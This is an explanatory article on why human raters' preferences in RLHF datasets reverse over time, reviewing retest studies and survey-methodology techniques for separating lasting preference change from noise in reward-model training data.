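# How Raters' Preferences Change over Time, and What Reward Models Should Learn from It

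## What does a preference dataset record, and what does it leave out?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's opinions of the systems' answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. People called raters judge AI responses, and their judgements form a preference dataset. Developers use this dataset to train a reward model, a separate model that scores new responses roughly as the raters would have. They then use those scores to train the AI system.

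Most preference datasets record each judgement once. If a rater preferred a short answer to a long one in March, the dataset records that choice but not what the same person would pick in September. How much this matters depends on how often and why people change their answers.

### One judgement, from prompt to trained system

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" An AI system writes two responses. Response A says in two sentences to blot the stain, then soak the shirt in cold water and detergent. Response B gives the same advice in nine steps, with a warning about bleach. A rater reads both and picks A. The prompt and its two responses form an item, and the rater's pick is its label.

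Raters often give a finer answer than a choice between A and B. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point scales that run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce these answers to A or B before training, which discards the strength of the preference. In the notation of *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each row then has four entries: the prompt, the two responses, and a label that is either 0 or 1.

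Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, divide the RLHF pipeline into comparison, reward modelling and fine-tuning, and identify three assumptions behind it. These are that each rater has a preference about the responses, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling the raters recovers the true signal where they disagree. Research on disagreement between raters has questioned the third assumption. Much less research has examined whether each rater had a stable preference to begin with, although a preference that is gone by next week is a poor training target.

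Developers also run the pipeline more than once, because a reward model works best on text like the text it learned from, and so they want judgements on responses from the current version of their AI system. Lambert describes vendors delivering labels in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks, and says Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. A rater who stays for a whole project may end up judging a different AI system from the one they started on.

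### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn labels into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of response A to prompt $x$. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]}}$$

The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 73 out of 100 labels on the wine-stain item favour A, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1.

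The formula takes in a prompt and two responses. It has no term for who the rater was or when they answered. Liu and colleagues explain that leaving these out assumes each label is a random draw from a whole population, and that the model is meant to estimate the share of that population that prefers A. They add that developers mostly make this assumption without noticing.

Different situations can produce the same 73 labels, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of 1 in all of them. Perhaps 73 people always prefer A and 27 always prefer B, and none of them would answer differently if asked again. Perhaps all 100 people lean the same way and each picks A 73% of the time, so about 39 of them would give a different answer the next time ($2 \times 0.73 \times 0.27$). Or opinion may have changed, with half the labels collected in the spring, when 60% chose A, and half in the autumn, when 86%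 did. If the population is the same in both seasons, at least 26 in every 100 people switched from B to A.

A reversal occurs when the same rater answers the same item differently at another time, whatever the reason. Suppose a rater picks A in March and B in September. The two rows cancel, so the gap between A and B that best fits them is zero. If the rater was quite sure both times, the reward model has learned that they were indifferent when they never were. The standard formula doesn't account for the order of the rows, though statisticians have built versions with a time term.

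### Why a second answer can differ from the first

It helps to write down what could have gone into the September answer. Let $m_{it}$ be the margin by which rater $i$ leans towards response A at time $t$. The rater picks A when the margin is above zero and B when it is below. For a single item,

$$m_{it} = T_i + D_{it} + L_{it} + S_{it} + Q_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

- $T_i$ is the trait, the settled preference the rater had at the first asking. This one liked short answers.
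- $D_{it}$ is preference drift, a lasting change since then. After a summer of using chatbots for housework, the rater has come to want all nine steps.
- $L_{it}$ is the learning effect, a change that comes from practice at rating. Three hundred items later, the rater has picked up the habit of checking for missing steps, though they want the same things from an answer as before.
- $S_{it}$ is the state, which belongs to one occasion. In March the rater was in a hurry.
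- $Q_t$ covers the question as the rater met it: the wording of the item, the instructions, the interface, the AI model behind the responses.
- $\varepsilon_{it}$ is random error, such as a slip of the mouse.

The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this. If every rater has the same trait, equal to the gap in scores, if drift, learning, state and question are all zero, and if the error follows a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the formula above. Any difference between people or between months is then part of the error.

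Some of it is error. Liu and colleagues model a rater who reads some items carefully and chooses at random on the rest. If careful reading would favour A 90% of the time and the rater is careless on one item in five, A wins 82% of the time, and the fitted reward gap between A and B shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. This kind of carelessness makes the preference look weaker but doesn't reverse it.

Other cases are harder to classify. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, for raters who had happened to score an identical exchange more than once. One rater scored a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. People have hardly any preference about a greeting like this, and survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, meaning that the trait is close to zero and the scores are mostly error.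 Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the reply struck the rater as balanced on one day and evasive on another, which would make the difference a matter of state. That seems plausible, but two scores are not enough to establish it, because a rater who had permanently come to dislike neutral replies would have left the same record.

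Changes in how preference data is collected or categorized are easy to mistake for changes in raters' preferences. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, runs a public website where visitors compare two anonymous AI models and vote. LMArena (2025) found that the share of prompts in its "instruction following" category had fallen sharply, mostly because the site had switched the AI model that assigns the categories. The site had also launched an interface that let visitors continue after a vote, with the winning response carried into the next round. When LMArena included these later votes in its calculation, the scores of all Google's Gemini models dropped. Both shifts could have happened without any change in visitors' preferences.

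The margin also shows why a reversal is a poor measure of change. A rater whose margin falls from 3 to 0.5 still picks A, while a much smaller shift, from 0.2 to −0.2, reverses the choice. Two answers to one item give only one comparison, with five possible explanations. An anchor item, which researchers repeat unchanged, holds most of $Q$ constant as long as the instructions and interface also stay the same. Separating the other four explanations requires asking the rater more times or running an experiment.

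### Changed people or different people

All of this requires asking the same person again. Cross-sectional data record each person once, as a single opinion poll does. Repeated cross-sections are a series of such polls, each with a new sample. A panel records the same people repeatedly, and each round is called a wave.

Repeated cross-sections show how a population's preferences change over time, but they can be badly misleading about individuals. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users prefer short answers in April, and by September an equal number of newcomers has joined, of whom only 30% prefer short answers. The polls would show a drop from 70% to 50%, though nobody's preference has changed. It is just as easy to miss real changes. If 20 users in a hundred switch from short to long and another 20 switch from long to short, the polls would show no change, though 40 people have changed their preference.

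The first of these mistakes has a large real example. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it from January to March that year, so that most of the remaining users would be new. They drew two samples from these users. The first is a long series of daily cross-sections, each with about 1,000 random conversations. The second is a panel that follows 11,905 users through all their conversations.

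In the daily samples, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The number of messages per conversation rose by about half. One possible explanation is that people were learning what the chatbot could do.

The panel mostly contradicts that. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the first and last quarters of each user's history. Users' sentences grew 6–10% longer, and the share of tasks completed rose by at most 2%; the corresponding changes in the population were about three times as large. Messages per conversation moved in opposite directions in the two samples, falling over time among users active on 11 to 25 days. To find the source of the population trend, the researchers grouped people who had used Copilot on only one to four days, too few for much learning, by the date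 they first appeared. Those who arrived later already behaved like the later population, so newcomers with different habits had produced most of the trend.

This finding carries over to preferences only to a limited extent, because the study measured what people asked for and how they wrote, and a person can keep the same habits while coming to prefer different answers. It also averaged over users, so individual changes in opposite directions would cancel out. Still, the warning applies directly to anyone who retrains a reward model on a new batch of raters every few months. If the new labels differ from the old ones, the first thing to check is whether the same people gave them.

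### What public datasets contain

Detecting even one reversal in a rater's preferences requires a persistent rater ID, a record of when the rater made each judgement, and an item that the rater judged twice. Public datasets tend to have one or two of these.

LMSYS (2023), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, released 33,000 conversations from the site, each with an anonymised user ID and a timestamp. The conversations lack repeated prompts because visitors write their own. LMArena later released 140,000 conversations, whose key fields identify the session and the order of votes within it, but not the visitor. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* page, prompts in this release almost never recur from one pair of models to another. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes 6,858 votes on AI-built websites, each stored with the prompt, the two websites, and a log of how the AI systems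 built them.

When a dataset does collect several judgements on the same item, they usually come from different people. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 response pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons, with at least ten raters on each of more than 2,500 prompts. Both datasets are useful for studying how people differ from one another, but they don't show whether a given rater would answer the same way next month.

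PRISM comes closest to a panel. Its 1,500 raters gave their judgements in 2023, and two years later *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of them and linked their new records to the old. By then 76% used AI more often than before, and the share using it daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet when they saw the statement they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Agreeing with an old statement is an easier test than answering afresh, and nearly half the raters edited theirs when offered the chance, though mostly lightly. The raters also wrote new prompts and judged different AI models the second time, so the two waves have no items in common.

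Commercial datasets may also record who made each judgment and when, since a vendor that pays raters by the task presumably has this information. Outsiders cannot check. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open AI model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Public studies rarely ask raters to repeat their judgments, and those that do are small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten raters rejudge 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of the comparisons.

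## How often do raters reverse their own answers?

People seem to reverse between about a tenth and a third of their answers within days, more often when the choice is close. That range comes from only a few studies, and in the largest, participants decided who should get a kidney rather than judging AI responses.

### Six repeated choices about a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, including child dependents, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes, and the years of life a transplant would add. A session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Sessions were 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five were in the study for a little over eight days. The results cover the 404 of the 1,410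 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

Six of the comparisons were anchor items, which appeared twice in every session, so a participant saw each one between six and ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients each time to make the items harder to recognise. They also varied how hard the choices were. In the easiest items, nearly every feature favours the same patient. In one of the hardest, Patient A has waited nine years to Patient B's seven, could work ten more hours a week, and has no violent crimes to B's two. But B has four dependents to A's two, would gain 15 years of life rather than 10, and drank less.

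To score consistency, the researchers took each participant's more common answer to an item and calculated how often they gave it:

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the participant gave their more common answer}}{\text{times the participant saw the item}}$$

On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the item.

This measure makes people look steadier than they are. Someone who picks A on eight occasions out of ten has a stability of 0.8, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of their answers contain one A and one B, so two answers drawn at random would differ 36% of the time. The measure also counts agreement with whichever answer is more common, so even someone who tosses a coin would score about 0.66 on average over six askings. That is a departure rate of 34%, so a rate of 20% is more than halfway to answering at random.

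Participants' second answers contradict their first roughly 7–14% of the time on the most stable item and 22–38% of the time on the least stable. The exact values depend on whether a few participants account for most of the changes.

Boerstler and colleagues (2024) had already used a similar design, with fewer than 50 participants in each study. According to Keswani and colleagues, those studies found that people were least consistent in their own answers on the scenarios where they disagreed most with each other. The larger study found the same association.

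Close choices explain a good part of the instability. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers on the other comparisons and used it to score the two patients in each anchor item. The closer the two scores, the less stable the answers. We would expect this if every answer contains some error, since a small error can reverse a close choice. Participants who drew on more features were also less stable, and those who took longer to decide were modestly less stable.

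### Changing answers and changing rules

Someone can waver on a hard case without changing how they weigh the features. To look for changes in the weighing itself, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each participant's 60 answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and corrected the rate of agreement for chance:

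$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons, and chance alone would give 50%, the model stability is 0.7.

A score below 1 doesn't show that the person changed, because 60 answers give only rough estimates of eight weights. The effect of time is more informative, since fitting error should be about the same whether two sessions are two days apart or eight. Agreement fell as the gap grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

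The researchers then split the participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups. "Steady" here means only steadier than the median.

| Answers to anchor items | Fitted models | Participants | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Steady | Changing | 49 | Did the same, but started out using more features |
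| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Kept using many features, with much the same weights |
| Unsteady | Changing | 153 | Kept using many features, with shifting weights |

Keswani and colleagues give two possible explanations for the narrowing in the two groups with steady answers, and both would produce the same choices. Participants may have been tired and looked only at the feature they cared about most, or they may have worked out over several hundred decisions what they thought was important.

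The group that was unsteady on both measures is the largest and the hardest to interpret. The measure of shifting weights adds up squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise, and part of this group's strong upward trend (a correlation of 0.74) comes from how the measure is calculated. A participant who answered partly at random would also get different fitted weights every session. Participants in this group decided faster than those who reversed their answers but kept stable weights. Some of them may have been changing their minds while others had no consistent rule for choosing.

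The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry model with a small neural network on each participant's answers and tested it on held-out answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. No model could eliminate this gap entirely, because if someone departs from their usual answer a fifth of the time, a model can correctly predict at most four-fifths of their answers.

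Keswani and colleagues also trained models on a single session and tested them on the later ones. For the group unsteady on both measures, the error rate grew significantly with the number of comparisons since training in three of four cases, and the increase narrowly missed significance in the fourth. If the only cause were i.i.d. noise, which is equally likely on every occasion, the predictions would have been equally bad in every later session. The growing error is the best sign in this study that some participants' way of choosing changed within the week, although fatigue or practice could have caused the change. Telling these explanations apart takes a statistical model of the errors.

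### Asking again about AI outputs

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had only ten raters, but it is closer to what reward models learn from. Raters compared two replies to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They preferred the same reply on the retest in 68% of comparisons, and were more consistent when their first preference was stronger. They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called a reply "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

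That fits the kidney study, since a slight preference is a small margin. But a 15-point gap could easily be due to chance with so few comparisons, especially when each rater supplied several of them. Raters could also answer "about the same", and a second-time tie apparently counts as disagreement, so some of the remaining 32% may have changed from a preference to a tie rather than to the opposite preference.

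Because of these results, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs with a strong preference. It predicted 72.8% of them correctly, which they describe as approaching the raters' own consistency of 73.9%. That makes it sound as if there was little left to gain, but retest agreement isn't necessarily the ceiling. Suppose a rater picks their favoured response with probability $p$ each time, independently. Two answers then agree with probability

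$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 73.9% when $p$ is about 0.85. A perfect model would be right 85% of the time. If raters are instead certain about roughly half the pairs and toss a coin on the others, the ceiling really is about 74%. One retest can't show which of these is closer to the truth.

The study with the longest interval between ratings also has the smallest sample. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), disability organisations each chose a representative to rate how well AI-generated images portrayed their community. One representative rated some of the images again six months later, on the same five-point scale. The two sets of ratings had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. Most of the changes were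 by a single point.

The researchers looked at some of the images whose scores had changed and concluded that the rater had become more critical. In several cases the rater had lowered a score, apparently after noticing a blindfold, an implausible guide dog or a misused cane. Such a learning effect is plausible, but these are selected examples, and in one of them the score moved in the opposite direction. The overall distribution of scores was also similar in both rounds, whereas a rater who had become stricter in general should have given lower scores overall. The second round was shorter too, which may have left more time to look closely at each image.

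### Answers without a settled preference

Some reversals may come from non-attitudes, answers with no real preference behind them. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 described how people answered the same political questions months apart. On several issues, the two sets of answers correlated so weakly that many respondents might as well have answered at random, and Converse concluded that these respondents had no attitude to measure.

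Later research, which Ghafouri and colleagues review, suggests that people answer questions they have no opinion on because they want to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Answers shift dramatically when a survey includes a "don't know" option, which a rater who has to pick A or B doesn't have.

Psychologists explain unstable answers differently. They propose that people construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. In an experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. A constructed preference still carries information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. When a preference is constructed, the rater's state and the wording of the question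 make large contributions to the rater's margin.

Ghafouri and colleagues' search of PRISM began with similar exchanges that the same rater had scored at least 15 points apart. There were 136 among 683 candidate pairs, but in more than half of the 136 the chatbot's replies weren't identical, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. After also requiring that the same AI model wrote both replies, the researchers had 44 true repeats, with an average difference of 35 points. They sorted these into four types:

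- **Non-attitudes (25 cases).** The content gives no plausible basis for a preference. One rater scored a correct explanation of the rules on burying a geocache 89 on one occasion and 15 on another.
- **Constructed preferences (14 cases).** There is more than one reasonable way to judge the reply. When a chatbot agreed to change the subject during a conversation about slavery, a rater gave it 90 and 59. It could seem tactful or evasive.
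- **Measurement artifacts (4 cases).** The rater seems to have misread the reply or the task. A chatbot that merely repeated the user's question got 47 and 1.
- **Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case).** A chatbot agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and the rater gave it 63 and 85.

The 57% share of non-attitudes comes from 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected for being inconsistent. They acknowledge that the shares aren't base rates, so the figure can't be generalized to all inconsistent answers, let alone all answers. The classification also depends heavily on content. All 18 greetings, thank-yous and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, but the researchers used that label mainly when they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about the exchange. Some of these cases may have a simpler explanation. PRISM raters scored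 replies during a conversation, so a low score for "You're welcome" could reflect the rater's opinion of the advice that came before it.

The paper's most striking figure is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The figure comes from a different dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 raters scored how harmful various prompts were. None of them scored the same prompt twice, so the figure doesn't measure reversals. The paper calls raters inconsistent if their scores for different prompts on one theme were widely spread compared with random sets of their own scores. But prompts on one theme can differ a lot, and a rater who gives a cautious question about self-harm a 10 and a dangerous one a 90 would count as less consistent for distinguishing between them.

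The raters with the wider spread gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, so removing them would raise the average score. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated verdicts by groups of five raters. The majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when the groups contained only the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they contained only the less consistent half, so removing either half changed some verdicts.

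PluriHarms has better evidence on wording. It includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the time a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The raters as a group also scored the first version 15 points higher. Perhaps its phrase about ignoring alarms sounded worse. If so, the wording moved many people's scores in the same direction, and averaging over raters wouldn't remove the effect.

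### Missing a swapped choice

If raters' preferences are weak, they might not notice when someone switches their answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this by having 50 raters each compare 20 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. On half the trials, the next page showed the response they had selected and asked them to explain their choice. But on four trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had picked it.

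Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters never objected. One rater had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the rater praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. People notice between a third and a half of swaps involving moral and political statements.

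A missed swap isn't a reversal, because the rater made only one choice. It also doesn't show that the rater had no real preference. Wu used AI models to sort the written explanations and checked the results by hand. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the explanation matched the response the rater had originally chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped response, and most of the rest were too vague to match to either. Nine raters who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some raters probably noticed a swap but said nothing out of politeness or doubt. The page also showed one response at a time, while many professional rating tools show both at once.

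Earlier research found that when people were given a face they hadn't chosen and accepted it as their choice, the swap influenced their later choices. So a retest that reminds raters of their earlier answers could change the preferences it is meant to measure. Hiding the earlier choices, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, avoids this.

Wu also swapped some of the labels in the Anthropic dataset before training reward models on it. With 10% of labels swapped at random, the smaller of two models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, which a developer would probably not notice. Yet the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Swapping the closest 30% of pairs nearly wiped out the gap, while swapping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. This is worrying because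 real reversals are most common on close pairs. However, the test is harsher than ordinary wavering, since Wu swapped every label in the closest 30%, and raters who chose at random on those pairs would get only half of them backwards.

### Is it only inattention?

Some raters are careless. Anyone who gave 47 out of 100 to a chatbot's verbatim repetition of the question probably hadn't read it. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that better screening would not solve the problem, because inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items, and because the inconsistencies vary with content and wording.

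However, passing an attention check is weak evidence that a rater was paying attention. In the kidney study's check, raters chose between a patient who was certain to reject the kidney and one who was certain not to. That catches people who click at random, but probably not people who skim.

The differences between items are better evidence. Someone who clicks at random does so on easy and hard items alike. If random clicking caused all the departures on the steadiest kidney item, about 6%, it should cause about 6% on the other items too. That would leave most of the 20% on the least steady item unexplained.

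Skimming could still produce this pattern. If the order of the lines changes every time, a participant who reads only the top line of each comparison would depart from their usual answer one time in eight when seven of the eight features favour the same patient, and half the time when four favour each. Harder items would therefore look less stable even if the participant had firm views and just wasn't reading the other lines.

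Keswani and colleagues found slightly less stability among people who took longer to respond, which is evidence against skimming as the main explanation. But participants who were unsteady on both measures responded faster than those who were unsteady only in their answers, so skimming may well be part of the reason. Researchers could settle this by paying a random half of the participants to slow down and comparing how often each half reversed their answers.

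Screening would also need a way to tell in advance whom to exclude. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict which PluriHarms raters had widely spread scores from their age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological traits. These factors explained almost none of the variation, and the theme of the prompts mattered more than who the rater was.

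## How can lasting change be told from noisy answers?

In the 1970s, survey researchers were already trying to explain why people reversed their answers. They asked the same people questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, on two occasions. In *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, Smith and Stephenson concluded that a retest picks up both error and true change, and that separating them is difficult at best.

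A third wave of ratings helps show whether changes last. Repeating an item within one session shows how often raters contradict themselves when their preferences have had no time to change.

### What a third wave adds

Suppose half the raters prefer response A and half prefer response B. Each time a rater answers, there is a 5% chance they pick the response they don't prefer. Between waves, each rater also has a 5% chance of changing their preference.

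If a rater's preference stays the same, their two answers differ only when exactly one of them is a mistake. The chance of that is

$$q = 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

If the preference has changed, the two answers differ unless exactly one is a mistake. Write $c$ for the share of raters whose real preference differs between the two waves. The share who reverse their answers is then

$$R = c(1-q) + (1-c)q$$

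After one interval, $c$ is 5%, which gives 13.6% reversals. After two intervals, $c$ is 9.5% rather than 10%, because a few raters change and then change back. Reversals rise to 17.2%.

A researcher with only the first two waves sees the 13.6% and can't tell what produced it. Error alone would give the same figure if 7.3% of answers were mistakes, and so would true change alone if 13.6% of raters changed their preference in each interval. These explanations predict different results at the third wave:

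| Explanation | Reversals, wave 1 to wave 2 | Reversals, wave 1 to wave 3 | Raters who switched at wave 2 and gave the new answer again at wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error only | 13.6% | 13.6% | 50% |
| 5% error and 5% change | 13.6% | 17.2% | 63% |
| Change only | 13.6% | 23.4% | 86% |

With pure error, the rate is the same at every interval, while real changes accumulate.

The differences are small, so a study needs many answers to detect them. With a single item, a study would need about 800 raters to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 17.2% from 13.6% at the usual 5% significance level. More items per rater would reduce that number, though not in proportion, because a careless rater is careless on many items.

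### Reliability and stability

The sociologist David Heise published a general version of this method in 1969 that works for ratings on a scale as well as for choices between two options. In *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, Hout and Hastings (2012) explain that the method treats each recorded answer as a true score plus error, and that the true score at each wave depends on the true score at the wave before. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true scores rather than error. Stability is the correlation between people's true scores at two waves.

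Write $r_{12}$ for the correlation between the answers at waves 1 and 2, and so on, $\rho$ for reliability, and $s_{12}$ and $s_{23}$ for stability over the two intervals. The model implies that

$$r_{12} = \rho\, s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho\, s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho\, s_{12}\, s_{23}$$

Error lowers all three correlations by the same factor, while change lowers $r_{13}$ twice. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities:

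$$\rho = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}, \qquad s_{12} = \frac{r_{12}}{\rho}$$

With two waves there is one correlation and two unknowns, so any number of combinations would fit.

In the example with 5% error and 5% change, the two responses are equally popular, so the correlation between two waves is $1 - 2R$. This is 0.729 for neighbouring waves and 0.656 for the first and third. The reliability is therefore $0.729^2 / 0.656 = 0.81$ and the stability is $0.729 / 0.81 = 0.9$, which convert back to exactly 5% error and 5% change.

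The GSS normally draws a new sample each time, but between 2006 and 2014 NORC, the research organisation that runs it, interviewed some respondents three times at two-year intervals. Hout and Hastings applied Heise's method to 265 questions from the first of these panels. The median reliability was 0.92 for facts, such as people's age or religion, 0.71 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes. The median was higher for questions about sex and abortion (0.84) than for questions about race (0.49). A later analysis of all three panels, *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey* (Hout and Hastings, 2016), found reliabilities below 0.40 for 15 questions, mostly about discrimination and racial stereotypes.

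Suppose people's leanings follow a normal distribution, and they choose between two equally popular options on a question with a reliability of 0.66. About 27% of them would then give different answers on two occasions without any lasting change. Most reported reversal rates among raters are no higher than that. Raters therefore don't seem unusually fickle by the standards of attitude surveys, and their reversals alone are not a sign of preference drift.

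### Where three waves can mislead

Heise's method assumes, among other things, that a person's errors at different waves are unrelated. Smith and Stephenson warn that many errors are not random. Someone who lies to hide an unpopular opinion, for example, will probably tell the same lie next time. The method counts a repeated error as part of a stable true score. A rater who can't judge the medical advice in two responses and always picks the longer one would look highly reliable, though they might prefer the shorter one if they understood both.

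Another assumption is that the first wave affects the third only through the second. Hout and Hastings suspect this assumption failed for employment during the 2007–09 recession. People who had jobs in 2006 but lost them by 2008 were probably more likely to be working in 2010 than people who had been out of work all along. Those who found work again went from employed to unemployed and back, which looks like an error in the middle wave under this model. The same could happen with a rater who wants short answers during a few hectic months at work and then goes back to preferring long ones. The change would be real, but a three-wave analysis would treat at least part of it as noise.

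The method also assumes that answers are equally reliable at every wave, but raters may become more careful with practice or get bored. This is less of a problem, because the formula then gives the reliability of the middle wave.

Finally, the estimates can be unstable in ordinary samples. Reliability can't exceed 1, but five of Hout and Hastings's estimates were close to 1.1, and one was 10. When $r_{13}$ happens to be very small, dividing by it inflates the result. Three waves also give only three correlations, which leaves no information to check whether the model is right.

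### Separating a passing state from error

Anything that doesn't last until the next wave counts as error in Heise's model. With waves two years apart, that includes slips of the mouse, bad moods, busy weeks and a month of preferring bullet points. These differences matter when training a reward model, because a slip contains no information about what the rater wanted, whereas the short response may have been better for a rater in a hurry.

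Latent state–trait theory, which the psychologist Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed from the 1990s on, separates them. It treats a score as the sum of three of the terms in a rater's margin: the trait $T$, the state $S$ and the error $\varepsilon$. If these parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the scores. The share that belongs to the trait is the intraclass correlation:

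$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(S) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

An ICC of 1 means that each person gives the same score every time, and an ICC of 0 means that knowing who gave a score doesn't help predict that person's next score.

The ICC doesn't separate the remaining variation into state and error. To do that, researchers need at least two measurements in each session. Suppose raters score two very similar responses in every session, and the scores have a variance of 4. Two scores from the same session share the rater's trait and state, so the covariance of the scores, say 3, is the trait and state variance combined. Scores from different sessions share only the trait, so their covariance, say 2, is the trait variance alone. The state variance is then 3 − 2 = 1, the error variance is 4 − 3 = 1, and the ICC is 2/4 = 0.5. If preferences are also drifting,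 the covariance between sessions will shrink as the sessions get further apart.

Repeated choices between A and B work in much the same way. In the earlier example, raters who saw an item twice in one session would reverse 9.5% of the time, from error alone. This is the error floor. Knowing it, a researcher can solve the equation for $R$ and estimate true change from only two waves:

$$c = \frac{R - q}{1 - 2q} = \frac{0.1355 - 0.095}{0.81} = 0.05$$

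The 5% would include raters who were in a different mood at the second wave, so a later wave is needed to show whether the change lasted. The floor may also be too low, because raters who recognise an item can repeat their earlier answer from memory. This hides some of the error and makes the change between waves look bigger than it was. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues shuffled the layout for this reason.

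### A trait share that was mostly arithmetic

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, used state–trait theory to study people's writing on Reddit. They took three posts from each of 1,667 users who had posted in at least three different forums. Two text-analysis tools, one using word lists and the other an AI model, extracted features from every post. GPT-4o then used those features to fill in psychological questionnaires as though it were the post's author, producing scores on 26 dimensions of personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk.

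The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was about 0.27. Harry and colleagues concluded that nearly three-quarters of the variation came from the situation rather than the person.

The scores are hard to apply to reward models because they describe how people came across in forum posts, not which of two AI responses they would choose. A person may sound anxious in one forum and ambitious in another while wanting the same kind of answer in both. The study also estimated state and error together, so the "state" share of 73% includes all the mistakes that the tools and GPT-4o made.

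The 0.27 is itself too high, as Harry and colleagues partly acknowledge. When each person has only three posts, their average score varies by chance, and an uncorrected calculation mistakes some of this for a stable difference between people. Suppose the scores are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The averages of three scores still have a variance of $\sigma^2/3$, so the apparent trait share is

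$$\frac{\sigma^2/3}{\sigma^2/3 + \sigma^2} = 0.25$$

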